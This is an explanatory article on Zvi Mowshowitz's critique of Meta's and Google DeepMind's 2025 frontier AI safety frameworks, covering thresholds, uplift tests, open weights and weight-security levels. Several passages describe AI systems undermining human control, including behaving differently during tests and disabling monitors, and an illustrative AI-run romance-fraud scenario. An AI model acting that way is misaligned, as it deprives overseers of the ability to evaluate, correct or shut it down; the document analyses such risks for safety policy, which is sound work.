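# Zvi Mowshowitz's Critique of Meta's and Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Frameworks

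## The review and the two documents it judges

"On the Meta and DeepMind Safety Frameworks" is a review that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published in February 2025 on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. It covers Meta's first Frontier AI Framework and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both from the same week. Meta owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Both documents are frontier safety frameworks, public statements in which an AI developer says which capabilities or outcomes it treats as severely dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if it finds them.

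Mowshowitz thought DeepMind had improved its framework but still had a long way to go. In his view, Meta had gone from having no framework to publishing a document in which it all but admits it doesn't have one. He considered Anthropic and OpenAI further along than either company, but thought no developer's framework was sufficient.

Mowshowitz gives almost no argument in the post for putting OpenAI above DeepMind, and that part of his ranking is open to dispute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, compared five frameworks, including the two he reviewed. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* concentrates on Anthropic's and DeepMind's as the stronger ones. Neither Mowshowitz nor MIRI counts Meta's framework among the better ones.

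Part of Mowshowitz's verdict is about the companies more than the wording of their frameworks. He says early on that he is giving Meta no benefit of the doubt. He also thinks frameworks work only if the people applying them want to be safe, and he sees that desire as Anthropic's great advantage. A reader who trusts Meta more could judge the same text less harshly.

The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced Mowshowitz as a writer who had been a professional trader, game designer and startup founder, and whose blog now centres on long weekly updates about AI. By February 2025 he had already reviewed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first version of DeepMind's framework, so he was comparing the new documents with those three.

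### What he had asked of DeepMind in 2024

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, and Mowshowitz reviewed it in June. Like version 2.0, it was built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risk without mitigations. DeepMind defined CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It also described five grades of security for a model's weights and four grades of protection for models in use, but it did not specify which grades applied to which CCLs and left that mapping to future work.

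Mowshowitz wrote that DeepMind had mitigation levels but no mitigation plans, and this was the gap he most wanted filled. He would have accepted the middle security grade for the Gemini model at the time, with groundwork for moving up, and he thought it absurd that the leading laboratories seemed to be at the bottom grade. He wanted models with the most dangerous capabilities to have the top grade and not be deployed at all.

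He also objected to the testing schedule. DeepMind said only that it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power into a single measure, and DeepMind roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had chosen fourfold steps and OpenAI twofold ones. Wider gaps rely more on the assumption that capabilities grow smoothly between tests, which he did not think was safe.

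Mowshowitz also expected DeepMind to add persuasion, since the company had already tested Gemini 1.5 for it. He wanted a general search for dangers that nobody had thought to list. DeepMind had postponed dealing with misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against human interests of their own accord, but he wanted checks for it to start at once. He added that a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous inside the company, before anyone deployed it. Overall, in 2024 he called the document weak and unambitious.

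Version 2.0 met some of this. It ties each misuse capability to a recommended security level and has a section on AI systems that undermine human control. It still omits persuasion. The testing schedule became looser. DeepMind dropped the sixfold and three-month figures and now intends to evaluate its strongest models "regularly".

### What such a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of these frameworks in 2023 and has compared the ones companies have written since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025 and finds nine recurring elements, which fall roughly under four headings.

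A frontier safety framework starts with thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as predefined notions of risk that show when a developer has to do more to avoid an unacceptable outcome. The framework then describes the tests, including when the developer runs them and how it makes sure that a model shows its full ability. Mitigations lower the risk once a model gets near a threshold. The developer can protect the weights from theft, limit misuse of the deployed product and, if neither is enough, halt deployment or development. Governance covers who inside the company decides, who checks, and how the document can change.

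All of this depends on the company writing down its limits before it is under pressure to ignore them. Mowshowitz argues that once a powerful model is finished and a competitor is close behind, people will find it easy to justify going ahead.

On METR's checklist, DeepMind's version 2.0 has all nine elements and Meta's framework has eight, lacking only a stated frequency of testing. But METR recorded only whether a policy addresses each element, so a threshold too high for any model to reach would still count. Meta's score therefore doesn't refute the claim that Meta essentially has no framework. Mowshowitz accepts that Meta promises to stop development in some circumstances. He objects to how rarely those circumstances could arise, which can only be judged by reading the thresholds closely.

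### The Seoul deadline

Both documents appeared when they did because of a promise. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, Meta and Google among them, had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. The signatories undertook to

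- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples;
- describe how they would keep risks within those thresholds, and what they would do if a model met or exceeded one;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold;
- assign internal responsibility for all this, and be open with the public about how they carry it out.

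The commitments let each signatory company choose how to define its thresholds. It may use what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people will use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Meta and DeepMind could therefore respond to the same commitments with documents structured very differently.

The Paris summit was to open in the second week of February 2025. Meta's framework is dated 3 February and DeepMind's 4 February. Zach Stein-Perlman is a critic of the companies' safety policies, and Mowshowitz had agreed with his low opinion of DeepMind's version 1.0. On the day Meta released its framework, Stein-Perlman predicted in his post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* that several more would appear within the week, as companies tried to look as if they were meeting the commitments.

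The deadline affected the two companies differently. Meta had no comparable framework before, and its announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), presents the new one as fulfilling the Seoul commitment. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) makes the same point more critically, saying that Meta was not acting entirely by choice. Google already had version 1.0 but had not yet written its mitigation plans, so that version would have done little to meet the Seoul commitment. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the new version draws on experience, including applying the first version to Gemini 2.0. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported the update as an announcement ahead of the summit.

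### The two documents in outline

Google DeepMind has since updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to version 3.1, dated April 2026, and Meta has replaced its 2025 document with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The description below covers the versions that Mowshowitz read.

Meta (2025) starts from six catastrophic outcomes to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One is a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice; another is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways someone could use a model to help cause it, and gives examples of the capabilities the model would need. Meta first tests for those capabilities and, if the model has them, tests whether it can carry the scenario through.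 It then assigns the model one of three levels. A Moderate model gives no significant help with any scenario, and Meta may release it. A High model gives significant help, so Meta keeps it within a core research team until mitigations bring it down to Moderate. A model is Critical if a scenario would not occur without it and Meta cannot mitigate that risk, in which case Meta stops development.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) starts with what a model can do and sets critical capability levels for misuse in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research. A model reaches the CBRN level when it could significantly assist someone with few resources and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Two further levels concern what DeepMind calls deceptive alignment, the risk that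 an AI system purposefully undermines human control. Tests have an alert threshold, which a model should reach before the critical level, and an alert leads to a response plan. For the misuse levels, DeepMind recommends a degree of protection against theft of the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It also requires a safety case, a reviewable argument that the company has reduced the risk to an appropriate level, which an internal governance body must approve before general release.

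Meta and DeepMind both begin by asking how a model might cause severe harm, although Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes and DeepMind uses the answer to derive capability levels. They differ more in when a model reaches a threshold. For DeepMind, this happens when the model has, or is about to have, a dangerous ability. DeepMind says it chose its levels to be conservative because nobody knows how far they would translate into real harm. Meta does not want to rate a model as dangerous merely because it has a certain ability, so it waits for evidence that the model would help bring about a particular scenario.

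The lists of dangers also differ. METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the threats that frameworks most often cover. Meta has no threshold for automated AI research, nuclear or radiological weapons, or loss of human control.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model. A developer that keeps the weights private and offers the model through a website can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and fix safeguards that fail. If the developer publishes the weights ("open weights"), anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it, and the developer cannot take it back.

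This is Meta's usual practice, and Meta says in the framework that it intends to continue. Meta argues that free access spreads the benefits of the technology and increases competition, and in its announcement it calls open-sourcing essential to American leadership in AI. It also argues that openness aids safety because outside researchers can examine the models and improve everyone's methods of assessing risk. Mowshowitz concedes that evaluations get better once a model is released, but replies that by then they consist largely of seeing whether things go wrong.

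Meta ordinarily releases its models by publishing the weights, which is the outcome DeepMind's security levels are meant to prevent. Google DeepMind is concerned about theft because access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards", and this is equally true when the weights are published. Meta's listed techniques for reducing risk include filtering for misuse, blocking by location and releasing in stages, but these do little once other people have copies of the model. DeepMind can also revise its safety case and safeguards after deployment. Once Meta has published the weights, it depends on its original assessment being right, even about tools that did not exist when it ran its tests. The same threshold therefore provides less protection when Meta applies it than it would if DeepMind did.

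That argument applies only to models that are close to being dangerous, and both companies qualify their positions on such models. Meta rules out external release of anything it rates High. Google DeepMind says it may adjust its recommended security levels if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing weights outweigh the risks.

Even so, Mowshowitz was glad that Meta had published. He thought, as he had said of DeepMind's first attempt in 2024, that it is better to know a company's plans, even inadequate ones, because outsiders can then criticise them and the company can improve them. Criticism of Meta came quickly. By 6 February the Center for AI Policy had welcomed the admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, and had begun listing the document's omissions and ambiguities.

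## Meta's test for which dangers count

In its 2025 framework, Meta first uses one test to decide which catastrophes to cover, then another to rate each model by how much it would help someone cause one of them. Mowshowitz thinks that together these tests let Meta ignore most dangers.

### Choosing the outcomes and rating the model

Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one threat scenario along it that testers can simulate.
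- Catastrophic: the harm would be devastating, large in scale and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: with existing tools and resources, nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described, meaning at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage follows at once, or becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Meta lists six outcomes. The three in cybersecurity are an automated break-in to a corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage from scams run at scale. The three in chemistry and biology are people of low or moderate skill gaining medium-impact weapons, highly skilled groups gaining high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones, and such groups developing biological weapons with new capabilities.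 Mowshowitz called the cybersecurity list a good-faith effort and thought the chemistry and biology list workable within its narrow scope. Stein-Perlman thought the cybersecurity outcomes set a very high bar.

Meta rates models Moderate, High or Critical. The first two ratings determine only whether Meta may release the model. If a model appears to reach Critical, Meta pauses development, tries to reduce the risk, and holds an exercise to find out whether anything else would still prevent an attacker from causing the catastrophe. If it finds another barrier, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and rates the model again. If it finds none, development stays paused until Meta has identified adequate mitigations.

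These ratings depend mainly on two terms. A Critical rating requires that a model "uniquely enables" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. "Uplift", which separates High from Moderate, is how much the model improves someone's ability to do a task compared with a baseline. Meta gives no figure for "significant" uplift because it considers the science too immature, so senior managers decide what counts, with advice from experts.

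### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz argues, roughly, that Meta counts a threat only if it is concrete enough to simulate, leads directly to a specific catastrophe, and would be impossible without Meta's model. A threat that the model only makes easier doesn't count, however much easier it becomes. Meta can therefore dismiss vague threats as theoretical and well-understood ones as achievable by other means, and most threats are one or the other. If a threat does meet these conditions, Meta looks for another obstacle that would stop the attacker today. But that obstacle may be gone in a year, and Meta cannot recall weights it has already published. Mowshowitz thinks Meta fails to plan around the barriers that will last, as a company that releases models openly has to.

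Meta insists on concrete outcomes, which it contrasts with "theoretical risks from particular capabilities" that its technology may not plausibly present. But it only has to simulate one essential part of the route to a catastrophe, and some of its scenarios are loosely defined. One biological scenario requires only that small groups with low or moderate skill become able to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. The criterion therefore excludes few dangers from familiar weapons, but many more where nobody can describe the route in advance, as when an AI system undermines human control. Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake to ask which specific catastrophe would follow in that case, since a loss of control is a serious problem whatever comes next.

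Mowshowitz overstates Meta's test when he says a threat must be impossible by other means. "Net new" covers scale, attacker and cost, so a cheaper version of an old crime can qualify. In all three cybersecurity scenarios, the work is done for significantly less than criminals charge on the black market. Of the six outcomes, only biological weapons with novel capabilities are a new kind of harm. The other five are things someone can already do, made cheaper, faster or available to new people. A model that provides significant uplift can also be rated High, and kept from release, without making anything newly possible.

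### High, Critical and "uniquely enable"

Mowshowitz could not reconcile the wording for High with the rest of the framework. He wrote that the standard is reasonable if Meta means what it says there, but he wondered whether Meta would disregard it whenever a threat was not unique to its model. The confusion comes from Meta's drafting. Meta says it defines its thresholds by how far a model would uniquely enable a scenario, but then defines High and Moderate by uplift. The most natural reading is that Meta uses uplift to decide whether to release a model and unique enablement to decide whether to stop development. On that reading, his objection is much stronger against the promise to stop than against the promise not to release.

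Aidan O'Gara, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, had the opposite worry about the same wording. He welcomed the framework as a stronger commitment than he had expected, but asked whether any model could be rated High rather than Critical. The anthrax attacks showed that people can already make biological weapons, so any model that saves time or money makes an attack possible on a smaller budget. By that logic, any model that gives uplift also uniquely enables a scenario and should be rated Critical. This would follow if Meta could define a scenario at any budget. But where a scenario has a fixed benchmark, such as finding software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more, a model can help considerably without meeting it. The biological scenarios have no such benchmarks, so the line between High and Critical is as unclear there as O'Gara suspected.

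The Center for AI Policy asked what "uniquely" means if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Under Meta's glossary, a model does not uniquely enable a scenario that would occur without that particular model, which largely answers the question about other models. The question about human experts matters less, because most of the scenarios specify automation, low cost or unskilled attackers, so a team of experts would not be carrying out the same scenario.

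The Center also objected that a model has to have all the capabilities a scenario needs before it crosses a threshold, so one that helps with a single important step would not cross it. In Meta's text, having all the capabilities triggers further testing, and helping significantly with key tasks is enough for High. But a model that is excellent at one step and poor at the others might still never get the tests that would reveal its uplift.

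### Barriers that exist today

When Meta finds a further barrier, it says the model can move from Critical to High, which still rules out external release. Finding a barrier therefore lets Meta keep working on the model but not publish its weights, so Mowshowitz's question about what happens when the barrier falls is a weaker objection here than he suggests.

His point is stronger for the tests that produce a Moderate rating. Meta equips the model with the tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or carry out long tasks) that attackers could use in the "current ecosystem". It may also consider how hard it is for an attacker to get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised that Meta tests for the way it intends to release a model, which normally means without control over what users do. But he argued that when a decision is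 irreversible, Meta must also allow for better tools in future and for users who retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

### When a rival has a similar model

Mowshowitz feared that Meta would cite a danger in a competitor's closed model to justify releasing a similar model openly. Meta's definition of an uplift study supports this concern. Such a study compares people who have the new model with a control group that has only existing resources, and Meta lists "existing AI models" among those resources without distinguishing open from closed models.

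Stein-Perlman spotted the same loophole but added that it depends on how dangerous the existing model is as its developer offers it. If a rival's model refuses to help, the control group gets little from it, and Meta's model will still show a large uplift.

This matters a lot for Meta's fraud outcome, a fully automated confidence scam such as "pig butchering", in which the criminal builds a relationship with the victim before taking their money. The model would groom the victim, keep the operation from being shut down, coordinate across several platforms and move the funds. In an invented example, a criminal gang charges $100 per victim for this work and Meta's new model does it for $10.

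If no comparable model exists, the control group stays near $100. The scenario would not occur without Meta's model, so the model is Critical unless Meta can mitigate the risk in the deployment it proposes. Stein-Perlman thought Meta could easily avoid this rating by proposing a narrower deployment or pointing to safeguards so aggressive that they would make the model much less useful. Meta still could not publish the weights. If the model handled only the grooming and did it well, it would still be rated High.

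Suppose a rival already sells access to a closed model that does the job for $12. The scenario could occur without Meta's model, so the model is not Critical. The control group can use the rival's product, so Meta's model only lowers the cost from $12 to $10, which is hardly significant uplift. Meta could rate its model Moderate and publish it. Scammers who downloaded it could then keep using it even if the rival closed their accounts or fixed its filters the next month. If the rival's filters had worked during the study, the control group's cost would have been near $100 and Meta's model would have been rated High.

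The baseline can also shift once existing tools can run the scam at that price. The outcome is then arguably no longer "net new", and Meta reserves the right to remove outcomes that stop meeting its criteria. If criminals adopt AI themselves, the black-market price will also fall, making it harder for any later model to undercut it significantly.

One argument for measuring danger this way is that if anyone can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects few people and deprives legitimate users. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that most information about chemical weapons is already available, and that a model barred from helping with any existing type of weapon would lose much of its value as a science tutor or reference librarian. The weakness is that small increases in danger add up. Mowshowitz raised this problem with DeepMind's thresholds, arguing that if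 the baseline is the next best language model, developers can reach a very large increase in several stages, none of which counts as large.

DeepMind also makes its precautions depend partly on the rest of the industry, but it considers other developers' protections, while Meta considers their models. In version 2.0 of its framework, DeepMind said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Guarding one model does little good if attackers can obtain an equally capable one elsewhere. In version 3.1, DeepMind still says its mitigations would reduce risk effectively only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection. Both companies are considering marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available, so a careless competitor weakens the argument for caution at each. DeepMind would then probably protect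 its model less while keeping control of it, whereas Meta might release its model openly.

### The risks Meta left out

Mowshowitz listed persuasion, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research as missing from Meta's framework, and he took the omissions as a sign that Meta did not care about these dangers.

Meta's 2025 framework treats automated AI research only as an enabling capability that might make other capabilities stronger. Mowshowitz imagined a Llama 5 that builds Llama 6, which builds Llama 7. Under Meta's framework, this would matter only when Meta assessed another risk, such as a cyberattack. His complaint is fair because a system that improves its successors could change every other rating in the framework faster than Meta can repeat its tests. DeepMind, by contrast, gives this ability its own critical levels.

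The omission of nuclear and radiological weapons is easier to defend. The reader who wrote about chemical weapons also argued that the limiting factor in building a nuclear or radiological weapon is access to fissile or radioactive material, which a language model cannot supply. Meta later gave much the same reason for leaving out nuclear weapons.

In February 2025, neither company's framework covered persuasion. A commenter writing as a Google insider told Mowshowitz that the company was working on it but that it had not made it into the published version. Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework, but Meta has not added one.

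### The tests in Meta's 2026 framework

Meta published version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026, which appears to be the latest edition. It keeps the four criteria and three ratings, but Meta now relies mainly on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome.

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
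| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives significant uplift: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
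| Moderate ("Moderate or lower" in 2026) | No significant uplift: release | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy |

The old framework already let Meta release a High model once mitigations had brought it down to Moderate, and resume work on a Critical one once it had found adequate mitigations, so the new actions are less of a loosening than they sound. The conditions have changed more than the actions. "Uniquely enable" now applies only to part of the Critical level, and Meta has dropped the glossary sentence about a scenario that would not occur without "this particular model".

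Meta has also fixed most of the baseline problem. An outcome now counts as net new if nobody could achieve it without general-purpose AI, so a rival's model no longer disqualifies it. The fraud scenario used to refer to the black market and now compares costs with what is feasible without frontier AI. In the invented example, Meta's $10 scam would be compared with the $100 one even if a rival offered the same scam for $12. But Meta has kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group may use existing AI models. When Meta relies on such a study to decide whether a model contributes substantially, the rival's product could still make the contribution look small.

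For open releases, Meta now plans for attackers who retrain the model, and says it will train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. This addresses one of Mowshowitz's complaints about permanent release. His complaint about future tools still applies, because Meta prepares its test version with the tools of the "current ecosystem".

The largest addition is a section on loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with significant real-world impact, and have no feasible way of regaining that ability. The two outcomes it lists are losing the ability to evaluate a system's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. A system might cause these outcomes by, for example, behaving differently during tests or disabling its monitors. Meta still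 treats automated AI research as an enabling capability, but the scenarios now include one in which AI development speeds up until new capabilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them.

Meta tests for these outcomes in two stages. One way for a model to reach the first checkpoint is to consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Meta then gives the model harder tests, such as research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at the company.

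Meta assumes that a loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, without specifying which kind, and writes that many of the possible harms may not be foreseeable. For this area alone, it has dropped its requirement for a specific final outcome, which Mowshowitz objected to in 2025. Meta lists radiological and nuclear weapons only as an emerging area, alongside AI that operates drones and other physical systems, and has set no thresholds for either.

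Meta released the framework with Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) states that the same standards apply to open, controlled and closed releases, and that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks. The release broke with Meta's usual practice. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta kept the weights private, used the model in its own products and offered selected partners a private preview. Meta did not attribute the closed release to its risk tests, and it hopes to open-source later versions.

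## DeepMind's capability levels and the safeguards attached to them

Mowshowitz preferred DeepMind's capability levels to Meta's list of outcomes. His main complaint was that version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework set some levels too high and attached too little protection to them.

DeepMind has revised the framework twice since then, in September 2025 (version 3.0) and April 2026 (version 3.1). Version 3.1 was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed at the end of July 2026.

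### From a dangerous capability to a public release

To set a critical capability level, DeepMind works out the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs "early warning evaluations" on its strongest models, equipped with the kind of software that people will probably build around them.
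2. These evaluations have an alert threshold, set low enough that a model should trigger it before there is a risk of reaching the CCL between two rounds of tests.
3. After an alert, DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the CCL and writes a response plan. This usually means stronger security and safeguards. If the available measures may not be enough, DeepMind may put deployment or development on hold. If the model is still far from the CCL, it may only add more tests.
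4. For a misuse CCL, it develops safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering requests, and tests how well they hold up. The safety case sets out the results, along with how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do.
5. General release goes ahead only once a governance body has approved the safety case. DeepMind later updates the case through red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards.

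General release here means public availability without significant restrictions on users or uses, so version 2.0 does not require an approved safety case for a limited trial or for use inside Google.

Mowshowitz approved of acting before a model reaches the danger threshold. Safeguards take time to build and models improve between tests, so a developer that waits for proof of danger may act too late. DeepMind included a diagram of this principle in version 1.0 and dropped it from version 2.0, but Mowshowitz thought the company still followed the principle in spirit. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI also claimed to follow it and that Meta was doing something very different.

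Mowshowitz regretted that DeepMind had dropped its fixed testing schedule. He accepted that a rigid rule will sometimes be foolish, but he did not trust the companies enough to leave the timing to them. Outsiders could also use the schedule to tell how much warning to expect. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind planned to choose tests that a model would pass while it was still more than a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the CCL. DeepMind later replaced those figures with "regularly", which left the size of the margin unstated.

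DeepMind now ties its tests to releases. Under version 3.0, it assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and later versions if their abilities have grown materially. Under version 3.1, the first assessment comes before deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. This schedule is easier to check than "regularly", but it sets no equally definite test date for a model that Google keeps for its own use. The margin between alert thresholds and CCLs may also be smaller than Mowshowitz assumed. The new glossary puts the thresholds "marginally earlier" than CCLs, and DeepMind may move a threshold if a model triggers an alert while still far from the CCL.

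Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Mowshowitz had thought the CBRN and cyber CCLs rather high, and expected DeepMind to apply safeguards well below them. DeepMind has now made that explicit for CBRN, but has set no TCL for cyberattacks. A model that reaches the CBRN TCL needs an assessment of the remaining risk before external release, but not a safety case, and DeepMind recommends no particular security level for it.

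The safety case leaves DeepMind a lot of latitude. Mowshowitz thought the definition of mitigations still amounted to "take adequate mitigations". Version 1.0 had been more specific in requiring DeepMind, at its second grade of deployment protection, to demonstrate before release that safeguards would keep incidents below a number set in advance. Version 2.0 extended the safety case to every misuse CCL but dropped that target, and it mentioned only post-deployment red-teaming. Mowshowitz wanted red-teaming before deployment as well. DeepMind has included it among its examples of pre-release testing since version 3.0.

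### How large an increase counts

Mowshowitz worried that the thresholds in version 2.0 were substantially higher than the old ones. The texts partly support this. Version 1.0 had one biological level for helping amateurs develop known threats and another for helping experts develop novel ones. Version 2.0 has a single CBRN level that covers more kinds of weapon but only attackers with few resources, and the harm is now a "mass casualty event".

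DeepMind lowered its upper threshold for AI research. A model now reaches it by automating the whole research process at a competitive cost, rather than at a fraction of human labour costs. Mowshowitz wrote that the old level would have meant the singularity (runaway improvement by AI systems) was imminent, and guessed that it would still follow soon after the new one.

For the lower research level, DeepMind changed the threshold from a tripling of algorithmic progress to a doubling of overall AI progress from its 2020–2024 rate. Mowshowitz liked the change because the new threshold measures what people care about. Whether it is easier to reach depends on how much of overall progress comes from algorithms. If half does, tripling algorithmic progress doubles the total, and the two thresholds are the same.

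A model reaches DeepMind's cyber uplift level when it cuts the resources needed for high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". Mowshowitz asked what baseline DeepMind was using, and presumed it was a world without general access to language models. If the baseline were the next best model, a series of small improvements could add up to a large increase in risk without any one model reaching the level.

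DeepMind answers this in its footnotes. For cyber uplift the comparison is with 2024 AI tools, and for CBRN it is with using no generative AI at all. To see why this matters, suppose that an attack costs $27,000 with 2024 tools and that three successive models each cut the cost to a third:

| | Cost of the attack | Reduction from 2024 tools | Reduction from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $9,000 | 3-fold | 3-fold |
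| Second model | $3,000 | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| Third model | $1,000 | 27-fold | 3-fold |

With the fixed baseline, the third model reaches the tenfold threshold. None of the models would if DeepMind compared each one with the one before. Mowshowitz's worry therefore doesn't apply to cyber uplift or CBRN, but it does apply to the cyber autonomy level, where a model must "drastically reduce the cost" of an attack and DeepMind gives no baseline. For full research automation, the baseline is the cost of human researchers using AI tools, so the threshold gets harder to reach as the tools improve.

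In version 3.0, Google DeepMind adopted "no generative AI" as the baseline for every misuse level. This is stricter for cyberattacks because it also counts the help that 2024 models already gave. But DeepMind also removed the numbers. The tenfold reduction became "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the doubling of AI progress became a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous handling, but they look less precise to an outsider because DeepMind decides what is severe or substantial. DeepMind may also consider what rival models offer when judging whether its safeguards are good enough, which could bring back the step-by-step problem.

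In version 2.0, a model reached the lower research level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development. Since version 3.0, the wording has been "has been used", so a model reaches the level only after it has sped up progress, and any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold. DeepMind relies on its own experience because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research than it does itself, which makes its own rate of progress good evidence. Even so, waiting until a model has sped up progress fits poorly with acting before models reach a dangerous level.

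### Protecting the weights

In version 2.0, DeepMind recommends a security level for each misuse CCL, using a scale from RAND (2024). Each level describes the attackers a developer can probably keep out. RAND developed the scale using interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

- **SL2** stops most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, including capable groups that are not making this target a priority. The developer keeps the weights on servers only, logs sensitive access and requires strong authentication. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at this level.
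- **SL3** stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The developer lets fewer people near the weights, and they work through software that makes copying harder.
- **SL4** stops most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups, the kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year. The developer isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

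Only SL5, the highest level, is meant to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. DeepMind adopts the goals of these levels but does not specify which measures it would use to meet them.

| Critical capability level in version 2.0 | DeepMind, February 2025 | Mowshowitz | DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None reached | No recommendation | SL2 | No recommendation |
| CBRN uplift: significant help towards a mass casualty event | SL2 | SL3 | SL2+ |
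| Cyber autonomy: drastically cheaper attacks on poorly defended organisations | SL2 | SL3 | Level removed |
| Cyber uplift: tenfold saving on high-impact attacks | SL2 | SL3 | SL2+ |
| Research uplift: AI progress substantially faster, such as doubled | SL3 | SL4 | SL3 |
| Research autonomy: full automation at a competitive cost | SL4 | More than SL4 | SL4 |

Stein-Perlman also thought the recommended levels were low. Mowshowitz pointed out that the first grade above the status quo in version 1.0 already roughly matched RAND's level 3. But DeepMind had never assigned those grades to CCLs, so it did not lower an existing recommendation.

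DeepMind stops at SL2 on CBRN because it expects that the people this model would help most have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. That would be persuasive if attackers had to steal the model themselves, but a better-equipped group or an employee could take the weights and publish them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

DeepMind accepts that thieves could use a stolen model to launch cyberattacks at scale, but expects defences to improve as models do. It therefore considers the net harm of a theft ambiguous, and doesn't want to slow innovation with expensive security for an ambiguous benefit. Mowshowitz didn't accept this argument. It seems weak because, although better defences reduce the damage from a theft, DeepMind can let defenders use a model while keeping its weights secure.

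His case is strongest for full research automation. DeepMind itself says that such a model could quickly lead to far more powerful ones, and that this might be catastrophic if attackers controlled the model. States would have strong reasons to make stealing it a top priority, and SL4 is not designed to stop such an effort. Version 1.0 had a grade roughly equivalent to RAND's level 5, but version 2.0 recommends nothing that high. DeepMind emphasises that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 for this capability. Mowshowitz agreed that how soon a company needs SL4 depends partly on the rest of the industry, but he thought it rather crazy to consider releasing such a model if nobody else had released a better one.

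Mowshowitz also asked why Google would not have at least SL2 for every model worth deploying. The unidentified person writing for Google who mentioned the work on persuasion replied in the comments on his post that the company already did, and that the next level up "requires some work". Mowshowitz was glad to hear it. But if the reply was accurate, it also supports his complaint, because a Google model could have reached the CBRN level and both cyber levels without the company needing to improve its security.

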